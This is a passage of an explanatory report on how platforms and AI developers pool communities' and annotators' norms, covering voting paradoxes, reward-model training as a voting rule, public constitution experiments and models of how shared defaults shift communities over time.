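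Letting other packages compete may not produce one that beats all the rest. In the same example, forbidding everything beats allowing everything by three to two, and allowing only under-16s beats forbidding everything by the same margin. But allowing everything beats allowing only under-16s by two to one, with two communities indifferent. Kelly proves that with three settings, whenever the majority package loses to its exact opposite, each of the eight possible packages loses to at least one other. The result then depends on which packages the platform puts to a vote, and in what order.

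These comparisons measure a community's dissatisfaction by counting the settings on which it disagrees with the default. The patients' forum, the helpline and the school district all reject the assistant that remembers children's medical questions, but each agrees with two of its three settings, so by this measure all of them support it. A platform would have to ask about the combination to discover that they reject it.

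### Why asking about the combination isn't enough

Asking also creates what philosophers call the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) give the example of three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense if and only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet each premise has majority support, and together the premises imply that the group should make the sacrifice.

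The assistant example works the same way. If the platform also asks whether all three uses are acceptable together, every community says no. Majority voting then allows each use but rejects the combination, and no assistant can follow both instructions.

List and Pettit prove that this is not a peculiarity of majority voting. They consider any rule that turns individual answers to connected questions into collective answers. The individual answers are coherent, and the questions include at least two separate statements, the claim that both are true and the denial of that claim. No rule can meet all six of these conditions:

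| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every coherent set of answers that communities might give |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference which community gave which answers |
| Systematicity | The result on each statement depends only on the answers about that statement, in the same way for all statements |
| Completeness | The rule accepts every statement or its denial |
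| Consistency | The rule never accepts both a statement and its denial |
| Deductive closure | The rule accepts whatever follows from the statements it has accepted |

The proof needs only three communities and two uses. Suppose one community allows both medical advice and under-16s, a second allows only medical advice, and a third allows only under-16s. Three statements then have two supporters each: "allow medical advice", "allow under-16s" and "do not allow both". Anonymity and systematicity therefore require the rule to accept all three or none. Accepting all three is contradictory. If the rule accepts none, completeness requires it to accept their denials, which also contradict each other: forbid medical advice, forbid under-16s, and allow both.

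The same problem can arise with any larger odd number of communities, because adding pairs in which one community allows everything and the other allows nothing keeps support for the three statements equal. With an even number, the communities can split equally over whether to allow both uses, so the rule must accept either both the statement allowing this and its denial, or neither.

Anonymity and universal domain are hard to object to, but systematicity is more questionable, as List and Pettit acknowledge. It requires the platform to treat an answer about a combination the same way as an answer about one of its parts. If the combination creates a danger that none of the parts has, the platform has a good reason to treat it differently.

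### What each way out costs

The simplest way to drop systematicity is to poll communities on the individual settings and derive the combination from the results. List and Pettit call this the premise-driven approach. It always gives a consistent answer, but in the assistant example it allows all three uses despite a unanimous objection.

The platform could instead have the communities first rule out allowing all three uses together, then take the settings in order of priority and stop before breaking that limit. If medical advice and memory come first, both are allowed and the assistant can't serve under-16s, which is the patients' forum's package. Starting with medical advice and under-16s gives the helpline's package, and starting with memory and under-16s gives the school district's. Whoever sets the order therefore decides which community gets its package. The platform could start with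 the settings where a mistake would do the most harm, but communities may disagree about which those are.

Voting on whole packages also gives up systematicity, because the result for memory then depends on what communities think about the other settings. It prevents a package that nobody supports from winning, but in the assistant example the three communities' packages get one vote each, so they tie. Brams and colleagues recommend letting people approve several packages or rank them, which gives more information about acceptable compromises. They suggest this for two or three related propositions, which make four or eight packages. Ten settings would make 1,024, so somebody has to decide which settings to group together, and a wrong grouping could hide the interaction that matters.

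*The Price of Majority Support* (2022) proposes a compromise in which the default is the majority-supported package closest to the setting-by-setting result. This works well in the five-community example, where dropping any one of the three permissions gives a default that matches four communities on two settings each. Baharav and colleagues explain that when all settings count equally, some package always agrees with the majority on more than half of them and has at least as many supporters as opponents.

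That guarantee can fail when communities care about different settings, which seems likely for AI. A school may care far more about children's access than about memory, while a patients' forum may have the opposite priorities. Baharav and colleagues show that even with only two sets of priorities, every package with enough support can be very far from the setting-by-setting result. The compromise also relies on counting agreements, so it would not change the assistant that remembers children's medical questions.

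Other solutions give up universal domain by assuming that communities' answers follow a pattern. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority voting is safe if one can line communities up so that, on every setting, those that allow the use are all on one side of those that forbid it. For example, every community that allows under-16s might also allow memory, and every community that allows memory might also allow medical advice. With an odd number of communities, the default is then the complete package of the middle one. The three communities in the assistant example don't line up like this, and a platform can't make them do so.

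The platform can sometimes simplify the limits instead. Grandi proves in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* that if all voters respect a limit involving only conflicts between pairs of settings, the majority result always respects it too. This is because any two majorities overlap. If most communities allow memory and most allow under-16s, at least one must allow both. But three majorities may have no member in common. The platform could therefore replace "not all three together" with "no memory for under-16s", and if every community respected the new limit, so would the default. However, this would rule out the school district's tutor, which the original limit allowed.

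Giving up anonymity means letting some person or group decide. A company's policy staff, for example, could settle conflicts between the collective answers. List and Pettit suggest limiting such a power to these conflicts, with a right of appeal. This is probably the most realistic option for a platform, but it replaces the communities' judgement with the staff's where the communities' answers are hardest to combine.

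A platform can also give up a complete set of defaults and leave contested settings for new communities to decide. With *k* settings, it could adopt a permission or ban only if more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the communities agree. For three settings, this means more than two-thirds. Fewer than a third of the communities then oppose each adopted choice, so at least one community agrees with every adopted choice. The threshold rises quickly, and ten settings require more than 90% agreement. The platform must also avoid treating undecided uses as forbidden. In the assistant example, no use has more than two-thirds support, so doing this would ban every use, which is another package no community chose.

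The remaining conditions are consistency and deductive closure, and List and Pettit reject dropping either. An assistant still has to do something when a 14-year-old asks a medical question, and if its settings contradicted each other, whoever wrote the software would decide what it does.

### When communities hold votes of their own

So far each community has counted as a single voter, but its setting may itself come from a vote. Suppose three communities have three members each. Two members favour memory in each of the first two communities, and none do in the third. Two of the three communities vote to allow memory, so the default allows it, although five of the nine people oppose it.

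With more people, the mismatch can be much larger. To win, supporters need just over half the members in just over half the communities, which is barely more than a quarter of everyone. With 101 communities of 101 members each, 51 × 51 = 2,601 supporters out of 10,201 people are enough.

Social choice theorists call this the referendum paradox. Like Ostrogorski's paradox, it involves combining votes in two steps, so *Two-stage discrete aggregation* covers both in one general analysis. *The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election* (Feix, Lepelley and colleagues, 2002) lists several real cases. In the 1951 British election, Labour won 48.7% of the vote and the Conservatives 48.0%, but the Conservatives won 321 seats to Labour's 295.

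Weighting each community by its population can make the problem worse. After the 2001 local elections around the French city of Caen, left-wing parties had 54% of the votes but only 26 of the 70 seats on the area's joint council. The right had won all 26 of the city's seats. Caen had about 58% of the area's population, so allocating seats by population would have given the right an even larger majority. The underlying problem was that the 14,575 left-wing votes in the city earned the left no seats.

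Another option is to give each person equal influence, a standard that *Fair and Efficient Representation of the Citizens in a Federal Union* (Feix, Lepelley and colleagues, 2003) attributes to Penrose. People often try to achieve this by weighting each community by the square root of its population. Communities of 60, 20 and 20 people would have weights of about 7.7, 4.5 and 4.5, so the two small ones together could outvote the large one. Weighting by population would let the large one decide alone. But *Referendum paradox in a federal union with unequal populations* (Lepelley, Merlin and Rouet) proves that square-root weights don't always minimise the chance of the paradox, even with three communities.

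Counting individuals avoids the paradox. For online communities, though, it is unclear whom to count. One person can belong to dozens of subreddits, and many subscribers never post. The same person may want AI images banned in an illustrators' forum and allowed in a joke forum, so there may be no single opinion to record. It seems best to choose between counting communities and counting people based on whom the default will affect. If it sets the starting rules for new forums, counting similar forums makes sense. If it governs an assistant that individuals use alone, the platform should count people.

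### How often this happens

Anscombe's paradox largely depends on carefully chosen numbers. When Kelly simulated voters who answered at random, the majority package lost to its opposite in about 1.5% of cases with three issues and five voters, and in 3.6% with 21 voters. With seven issues, it happened in under 1% of cases.

Mbih and Valeu (2016), in *La vulnérabilité de la règle de la majorité aux paradoxes d'Anscombe*, calculated exactly how often these paradoxes occur with three issues, assuming that every division of voters among the packages is equally likely. As the number of voters grows, the frequency of Anscombe's paradox approaches 3.1%, and that of the broader version of the Ostrogorski paradox, where the winning preset is on the minority side of most issues, approaches 17.2%. Offering communities a choice between two presets is therefore considerably riskier than you would expect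 from the rarity of Anscombe's paradox.

The referendum paradox is also fairly common when opinion is evenly divided. With three equal districts, Feix and colleagues put its probability at 12.5% or 16.2%, depending on how they model voters, and the probability rises towards 20% as the number of districts grows. The paradox becomes rarer as districts are added when one side has a clear overall lead.

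All these figures come from artificial voters, and real opinions have more structure. Anscombe's paradox requires more than half the communities to lose on more than half the settings, which would put more than a quarter of all their choices on the losing side. The paradox is therefore impossible if the average majority is at least three-quarters. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) reports a result by Laffond and Lainé that it also can't occur if every two voters disagree on less than about 41% of the issues. The near-universal Reddit norms against slurs and personal attacks easily pass the three-quarters test, but settings on which communities are closely divided may not.

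A package that no community chose is much more common than Anscombe's paradox. Suppose 100 communities have 20 settings each, and each community has a 75% chance of agreeing with the default on any given setting, independently of the rest. Anscombe's paradox is then practically impossible. But each community has only a 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, chance of matching the whole default, so there is a 73% chance that none of them does. Real communities copy one another's rules, which makes exact matches more likely than this.

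Most of these unchosen packages would be harmless, because most settings have little to do with one another. To find the harmful ones, a platform would have to check directly for dangerous interactions between settings. Twenty settings form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, which is too many to put to a vote but few enough for a small team to review.

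## How AI training and public consultation pool norms

AI developers pool people's judgements mostly while training a model. The pooling rule follows from the mathematics of training and nobody announces it, whereas anyone can look up the rule when a platform takes a majority vote or a median. Some developers have also asked the public to vote on a model's principles. This makes the rule explicit, but its details still determine whose views count.

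### From comparisons to a reward score

To train a chatbot on human preferences, a developer has a language model write several responses to the same prompt, and annotators choose the one they prefer. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to give preferred responses higher scores than the others. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses without moving too far from its original behaviour.

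The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that someone prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A's score is one point higher, it predicts that 73% of people will choose A. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible. The method treats disagreement as noise around a single shared opinion, so it cannot distinguish a group in which 65 people always prefer A and 35 always prefer B from 100 people who each choose A 65% of the time.

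*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this procedure is closely related to an old voting rule, the Borda count. A response's Borda score is the average share of people who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. At the best fit, the share of comparisons the formula predicts each response will win equals the share it actually wins. A higher reward always means a higher predicted share, so the rewards rank responses in the same order as their Borda scores. The match is exact only with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can score every response independently.

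### A mild majority and a strongly opposed minority

Suppose a user asks for a satirical news story about a real politician, and 100 people compare three responses. Sixty-five like an unlabelled story best, find a "fiction" label slightly annoying, and like a refusal least. The other 35 want the label, would accept a refusal, and think the unlabelled story is dangerous.

| Response | Average share who prefer it to an alternative | Majority votes won |
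|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled story | 65% | 2 |
| Labelled story | 67.5% | 1 |
| Refusal | 17.5% | 0 |

The Borda count selects the labelled story, because everybody prefers it to a refusal. The Copeland rule, which counts majority victories, selects the unlabelled story. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent AI projects reduce each comparison to the majority's choice before training, which turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule. In this example, that step, which a developer may think of as cleaning the data, determines whether the minority's objection has any effect.

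The Borda count seems fairer here, but it uses people's rankings, which don't show how much they care. Suppose the majority rates the unlabelled story 10, the labelled one 9 and the refusal 0, while the minority rates them 0, 10 and 5. The labelled story then averages 9.35 and the unlabelled one 6.5. If the majority's ratings were instead 10, 1 and 0, and the minority's 8, 10 and 9, the labelled story would average 4.15 and the unlabelled one 9.3. Nobody's ranking changes between the two cases, so the Borda count would choose the labelled story in both, even though it is much the worse choice in the second.

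The last stage of training can make a model produce one response almost every time, even if its reward is only slightly higher than the alternative's. Only 35 people preferred the labelled story to the unlabelled one, yet the best-fitting rewards put it 0.08 points ahead. In the idealised version of this stage, the developer multiplies each response's original probability by e^(β × reward), where β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. If the original model produced both stories equally often, the labelled one would become about twice as common as the unlabelled one with β = 10 and nearly 50 times as common with β = 50.

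### Where standard training fails, and some alternatives

Near-duplicate responses can change the winner. Suppose the language model writes a second unlabelled story that differs from the first by a few words, and people split evenly between the two. Each unlabelled story now wins an average of 60% of its comparisons and overtakes the labelled story, which wins 56.7%, although nobody has changed their mind. This could easily happen, because language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer. One remedy is to give less weight to responses that have many close neighbours, but the developer must then decide when two responses count as close.

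Standard training can even reverse a unanimous preference. A real reward model can't score each response separately, because it has to apply what it has learned to responses that nobody has rated. Adjusting it to fit one comparison therefore affects many others. If those others have more influence on the overall fit, the model can give a lower score to a response that everyone preferred. Halpern and colleagues note that every standard voting rule avoids this failure. Annotators rarely all agree, but a method that can reverse a unanimous preference offers little protection to preferences that fewer people share.

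Asking each annotator for a second comparison could reveal more about how strongly people feel. If half of the annotators choose each response, they may all be indifferent or they may form two strongly opposed camps, and one comparison per person can't distinguish these cases. With two, indifferent people will often switch sides while committed people won't, and under some assumptions this is enough to recover the mix of opinions. The developer could then favour a response that benefits everyone by 2 over one that benefits half the people by 3 and the other half by 1, although the average is the same. Recording how long people take to decide can also help.

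Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, uses the pairwise preferences directly instead of converting them into one score. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat in an average head-to-head vote. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, all by the same margin, the model gives each response a third of the time. This method has the best possible worst-case guarantee when each person makes one comparison. Let η measure how reliably people choose the response that benefits them more. For large η, the best response can be at least about η times as beneficial as the one standard training selects, while Nash learning limits this ratio to about η/2.

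Nash learning wouldn't protect the minority in the satire example, though, because the unlabelled story wins both majority votes. It protects minorities better when people with weak preferences answer inconsistently. If the 65 people barely cared about the label and chose the unlabelled story only 55% of the time, that story would lose to the labelled one, with about 36% of all choices.

Developers can also train several reward models for people with different views and let the chatbot's answers vary. Those answers can match the overall mix of views and still misrepresent each group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that reverses these figures still matches the overall 50–50 split.

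### Which responses people get to compare

Annotators can only choose among the responses they are shown. If the 100 people had compared only the two satirical stories, the unlabelled one would have won by 65 to 35 under either rule. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives a more everyday example. Some users who write that they are struggling with a loss want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If the language model only writes secular replies, the annotators' choices can't show that anybody wanted a religious one.

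To see how far this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. The researchers had selected two responses to express opposite values and a third to balance them. The fourth was an ordinary reply from the language model Llama. Most prompts contrasted either secular with traditional values, or self-expression with physical and economic security. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had another model classify the values in their answers.

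People in every country varied widely, while the models' English answers almost all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The range of values in these answers covered only 41% of the human preference scores. The method may explain part of this contrast, because each person's score was based on far fewer prompts than each model's, which makes the human scores more scattered. But random scatter can't explain why all 21 models leaned the same way. Developers have released newer models since, so the 41% figure may be out of date.

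When one model wrote sets of four responses independently, an average of only 15% of the sets included a response with traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised security. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values, these shares rose to 60% and 53%. Models fine-tuned on the independently written responses learned almost nothing about a chosen set of values, even when the responses came from 21 different models. Those fine-tuned on the deliberately varied responses beat the original models on those values about 70–90% of the time.

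The researchers used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. These annotators were separate from the 15,000 survey participants. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can study defaults by applying different pooling rules to the same disagreements. However, the annotators gave their own judgments and did not represent any forum or school.

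### How developers combine conflicting ratings

A developer also has to decide what to do when annotators disagree about the same response. Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. Participants scored 1,761 prompt-and-response pairs on gender-related subjects for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. On average, raters disagreed roughly 85% of the time.

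Some disagreements followed gender or political lines. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers then trained seven models on feedback from different groups, using equal amounts of data. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings.

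The method of combining ratings mattered more. To compare methods, Ali and colleagues trained the models on everyone's toxicity ratings but handled disagreement in five ways.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity compared with no training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
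| Keep only responses on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Averaging raters' scores cut toxicity by 0.071 more than majority voting did, which is twice the difference between using women's and men's feedback. A plausible reason is that one alarmed rater can raise the average rating but not the majority rating.

The result for full agreement is harder to interpret because throwing out every disputed response leaves little data. The study shows that the pooling rule changes how strict a model becomes, but not which level of strictness would suit the raters best. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the trained models for toxicity, and the experiment didn't ask participants which model they preferred, so the largest reduction in toxicity may not be the one they wanted.

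Other technical choices had effects of a similar size. Replacing the five-point rating scale with a yes-or-no choice shrank the reduction from 0.242 to 0.198. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, one optimisation method reduced toxicity by 0.159 and another by only 0.020. A developer could therefore recruit a balanced group of annotators and still get a much stricter or looser model by changing the optimisation method.

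### Crossmod and one vote per community

The moderation prototype *Crossmod* was an early attempt to pool communities' judgements. It combined classifiers that imitated past moderation decisions in 100 subreddits.

In the data that Chandrasekharan and Gilbert describe, r/The_Donald supplied 184,168 removed comments, about 33 times as many as r/jailbreak. A single classifier trained on all the comments would have learned much more from r/The_Donald's moderators than from r/jailbreak's. Training a separate classifier for each subreddit and giving each an equal vote means that both communities have the same influence, whatever their size.

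In the developers' test, four moderators reviewed comments that *Crossmod* had scored. They would have removed 95.3% of the comments it flagged, but 98.3% of the flagged comments were still online. The moderators may have missed them, or they may be stricter when asked to judge a comment than when running a forum. Either way, automatic removal would have made moderation much stricter than it had been in practice.

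A shared default also has to work in communities that had no part in creating it. *MoMoE* (2025) describes a later system that combines several specialised moderation models, and tests it on 30 subreddits that were not used to train those models.

### Letting the public write the principles

Constitutional AI replaces many human comparisons with written principles. The developer gives the model an instruction such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and the model compares its own answers against it. Someone still has to choose the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked 1,002 US adults to do so. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI.

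Participants used Polis, a website where people propose short statements and vote on one another's. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests they couldn't meet through training, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

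Software then divided the participants into two groups by how they voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed with it and multiplied the two shares. They accepted statements for which this product was at least about 0.723. They chose this threshold because it gave the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, and they had no principled reason for it.

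A statement with 86% support in both groups passes, since 0.86 × 0.86 is about 0.74, but one with 100% support in one group and 70% in the other fails at 0.70. The groups count equally whatever their size, so if the second group contained only a tenth of the participants, the statement would fail although 97% of all participants supported it. Having more groups also makes it harder for a statement to pass. With 90% support in every group, a statement passes when there are two groups (0.81) but fails when there are four (0.66).

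*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The multiplication rule is much stricter than a simple majority, but it only protects minorities that the software identifies as groups. If a tenth of participants share a disability and are spread evenly across both groups, a statement can pass even if every participant with that disability rejects it. The objection therefore holds for scattered minorities, who may be the people a default harms most.

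Huang and colleagues tested the public constitution by training one model on it and an otherwise identical model on Anthropic's. About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public one put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, with a particularly large improvement on disability. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics, and people who chatted with both found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness.

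The public model declined to give political opinions more often than the model with Anthropic's constitution, which made its survey answers 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group. But it was more willing to answer controversial questions that evidence could settle. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The lower scores don't prove that the public got something it didn't want, since people can hold strong political opinions and still prefer a chatbot that keeps out of politics.

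The main weakness is that participants voted on each principle separately. The researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, so nobody voted on the full set. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) suggests that this matters. It compares constitutions built from people's stated reasons and values with constitutions that software inferred from their choices between responses. Participants had little preference between individual principles from the two sources, but on every measure they preferred the whole constitutions built from reasons and values. Even these constitutions lack public consent, because an algorithm selected principles that the people had never seen. The paper recommends that they discuss and ratify the result.

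Existing voting methods can choose a whole set of options together. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) connects decisions in AI development to these multi-winner elections and to other established voting problems. A multi-winner method could reserve some principles for smaller groups instead of filling the constitution with those that have the broadest support. The CoVal rankings of chatbot answers take another approach by showing how people would apply their principles.

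### Communities that write their own constitutions

CIP later built tools that let any group write a constitution for its own chatbot. In CIP's *Community Models*, members propose and vote on principles through Polis, and a principle needs high support in every opinion group within the community. For each question, the chatbot consults the constitution, drafts a reply, checks the draft against the principles and revises it, without any retraining.

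Three communities show how different the results can be. Sri Lankan journalists wanted a model that could explain technology policy in Sinhala, Tamil and English, using local examples. Nigerian influencers wanted it to warn of ethical problems and suggest local solutions before outside ones. The Second Life Project, whose members are rebuilding their lives after long prison sentences, wanted it to recommend legal counsel before contact with a parole officer. In the project's experience, ordinary advice to see a therapist can be risky for its members, because therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what they hear.

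All three communities finished their constitutions and received working chatbots, but members often didn't use them much. CIP concluded that people who want a different personal assistant can give an ordinary chatbot different instructions. It recommends collective rules for systems that individuals can't adjust, such as a school district's tutoring software or a hospital's triage system. This is sensible, but low use doesn't show that the constitutions were bad, since members may have liked the principles and still found a better-known chatbot more convenient.

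### Does cross-group agreement favour bland principles?

Requiring agreement across groups gives vague principles an advantage. Suppose a principle makes four specific demands, and 95% of people in each of two groups accept each demand, independently of the others. Only about 81% of each group accept all four. Multiplying the two groups' shares gives a combined score of 0.66, and the principle fails in the public consultation. A principle that makes only one of those demands scores 0.90 and passes easily. CIP found that people readily agree on ideas like "be fair" but struggle to define what an AI should do differently. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar criticism of the Borda count, which can favour a dull response that everyone finds acceptable over a distinctive one that some people love and others hate.

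*C3AI* (2025) cites research in which training on a few general principles made assistants fairly harmless, but more specific principles gave finer control over their behaviour. A vague principle also leaves its interpretation to the model. Two communities can both vote for "be respectful" when one means correcting a user's mistakes gently and the other means not correcting them at all, so they may still disagree about how the model should answer.

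Agreement can produce specific rules when people share a specific problem. The Second Life Project agreed on whom its members should talk to first, which is more specific than the "be careful" that any group might endorse. CIP thinks outside experts would probably have missed this need. The same rule would probably fail in a national vote, because most people have no reason to think about parole officers. How bland the agreed rules are therefore depends partly on how different the groups are, and a default can stay general if communities are free to add their own details.

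Even a blandly worded principle can change what a model says. Principles like "Choose the response that is as unbiased and objective as possible" probably explain why the public model defended the moon landing and avoided political opinions. Participants approved the wording without seeing either result. Huang and colleagues suggest showing people examples of a model's behaviour before they vote, and CIP recommends starting from questions that existing chatbots answer badly. Both changes would make agreement harder, but they would reveal disagreements before training instead of leaving the outcome to training.

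## How a shared default changes the communities that set it

So far, this report has treated communities' settings as fixed, but communities can change them after seeing the default that a platform or developer makes by combining them. Anchoring is the tendency of a community to move its setting toward the shared default, or to keep the default. For example, a moderator rewriting a forum's rules might borrow from the default instead of starting from scratch. If the platform later collects every community's settings again, the results will partly reflect its earlier default.

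### A simple model of anchoring

Suppose each community regularly moves a fraction *a* of the way from its own setting to the default, and the platform then recomputes the default:

new setting = (1 − *a*) × old setting + *a* × default

Communities ignore the default if *a* is 0 and adopt it immediately if *a* is 1. The table shows how the five communities that wanted strictness levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 change after ten rounds with *a* = 0.2.

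| Pooling rule | Default at the start | Default after ten rounds | Communities' settings after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1 | 1 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 2.0 |
| Median | 3 | 3 | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.8 |
| Mean | 4 | 4 | 3.7, 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.6 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 | 9.0, 9.1, 9.2, 9.4, 10.0 |

The default stays the same from round to round. When the default is the mean, the communities below it rise by as much in total as the community above it falls. When it is the median, the middle community is already at the default and no other community crosses it. But the communities become more alike, because each round shrinks the differences between them by a fifth, leaving 11% after ten rounds.

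Anchoring can therefore make a default look popular without making it better. Under the maximum, four of the five communities initially found the default far too strict. Ten rounds later, all of them have settings of at least 9, so a new survey would show almost unanimous support for a near-complete ban. A platform that kept only the latest settings would have no record that the communities had disagreed.

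The same thing happens with yes-or-no rules, except that *a* is the chance that a dissenting community switches to the default in each round. If 60 of 100 communities allow AI images and 40 forbid them, a default set by majority allows them. If a fifth of the dissenting communities switch in each round, only about four still forbid AI images after ten rounds.

How quickly this happens depends on *a*, which no published study appears to have measured for AI rules. If communities revise their rules about once a year, as subreddits do on average, 90% of the differences would disappear in about ten years with *a* = 0.2 and in about 45 years with *a* = 0.05. The Fediverse leaders who copied another server's rules in full had, in effect, an *a* of 1. The model also assumes that communities loosen their rules as readily as they tighten them.

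### When some communities refuse to move

Anchoring to the mean is a special case of the DeGroot model, in which people repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of everyone's. *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics*, a 2020 survey of such models, cites a proof that everyone ends up agreeing if and only if, after enough rounds, at least one person has influenced everybody. A shared default based on the mean meets this condition because every community influences every other through the default.

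*Unique Nash equilibrium of a nonlinear model of opinion dynamics on networks* (2023) explains that the final opinion is a weighted average of the initial ones. In the anchoring model, a community's weight is proportional to 1/*a*, so a community that moves half as fast counts twice as much, and the default shifts toward the communities least willing to follow it. If the community at 10 moves 10% of the way in each round while the others move 20%, they all end up at 5 instead of 4.

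If the default is the mean and the community at 10 never moves, the others eventually join it there. The default rises from 4 to 7 in 17 rounds and keeps rising. *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson, 2019) proves a more general version of this result. A single stubborn community can therefore bring the mean to where the maximum would be, only more slowly. If the default is the median, it stays at 3, the three other communities move there, and only the stubborn one remains at 10.

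Stubbornness has the opposite effect when everyone is a little stubborn. In *Social influence and opinions*, Friedkin and Johnsen (1990) proposed a model in which people's initial opinions continue to influence them. Sociologists had tended to explain conformity and lasting disagreement with separate theories, but this model can produce both. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) explains that each person settles on a weighted average of the initial opinions, which can differ from person to person.

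Even a weak attachment to original settings preserves a lot of variety. If the five communities give their original settings a weight of 10% in each round and otherwise anchor to the mean as before, they settle at about 2.9, 3.3, 3.6, 4.0 and 6.1, which preserves 36% of the original differences. This outcome seems more realistic than complete agreement, since subreddits in the 2018 study still had many norms of their own after sharing a site for years.

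However, communities may forget their original settings. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) describes a version of the model in which people hold a series of discussions and start each one with their final opinions from the last. New moderators might similarly treat the rules they inherit as the forum's natural position. If each generation of moderators preserves 36% of the differences it inherits, less than 5% will remain after three generations.

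### Google DeepMind's model of changing values

Three Google DeepMind researchers, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, apply these ideas to people who use personal AI assistants. In their model, each user has a set of values and a set of ideal values, meaning those that would work best in the user's circumstances. Four things change a user's values at each step:

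- The user makes small random changes.
- The user moves toward the average values of the people they know.
- The user moves toward the assistant's estimate of the user's values, which is partly out of date because the assistant learns from past behaviour.
- The user learns from experience and moves toward the ideal values.

The most relevant theorem concerns users whose ideals differ but don't change. Once users' values have settled, the assistant's estimates match them, so the assistant no longer affects them. The outcome depends only on how strong social influence is compared with learning. Without social influence, each user reaches their own ideal, and as social influence becomes much stronger than learning, everyone's values approach the average of all the ideals.

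For example, take two groups with ideals of +1 and −1. If social influence and learning are equally strong, the groups settle at +1/3 and −1/3. If social influence is ten times as strong as learning, they settle at about +0.05 and −0.05.

Tomašev and colleagues measure the loss as the average squared distance between people's values and their ideals. When everyone has converged, this equals the variance of the ideals. If the five communities' original settings were their ideals, the loss at a common setting of 4 would be (9 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 36)/5 = 10, and the community at 10 would account for 72% of it. By this measure, 4 is also the best setting they could share. A common setting of 10 would have a loss of 46.

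This theorem is about social influence, since it would give the same result if nobody used AI. An appendix to the paper comes closer to modeling a shared default by adding fixed values that the developer chooses. The assistant combines these with its estimate of the user's values, and its influence draws all users toward the developer's values. The researchers call this "constitutional pull".

Constitutional pull can make groups more alike even if they never meet. If the developer's values are 0 and the pull toward them is as strong as each group's learning, groups with ideals of +1 and −1 settle at +0.5 and −0.5 without any social influence. If the developer's values are +1, the first group reaches its ideal and the second settles at 0, so their average moves from 0 to +0.5, halfway to the developer's values. Unlike a default that a platform recomputes, the developer's values don't change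 in response to users, so they have the same effect as the community that never moves. The groups still don't fully converge, because they keep learning from their own circumstances.

In the paper's model, if institutions change in response to people's values, AI assistants that draw users toward the values they used to hold slow down institutions too. With the paper's standard settings, and institutions that adapt to users as fast as users learn, institutions change half as fast as outside circumstances if assistants have no influence and a third as fast if they do. A school district's AI policy might fall behind in the same way if the district based it on parents' views, and parents got those views from assistants that reflected what they used to think.

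These results come from simulated and idealised users, not from measurements of community settings. Applying them to communities means assuming that a forum changes its rules roughly as a person changes their values. In one experiment the paper cites, writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views. In another, short AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months. But in these experiments people moved toward what the AI argued, which supports constitutional pull more than a pull toward people's own past values.

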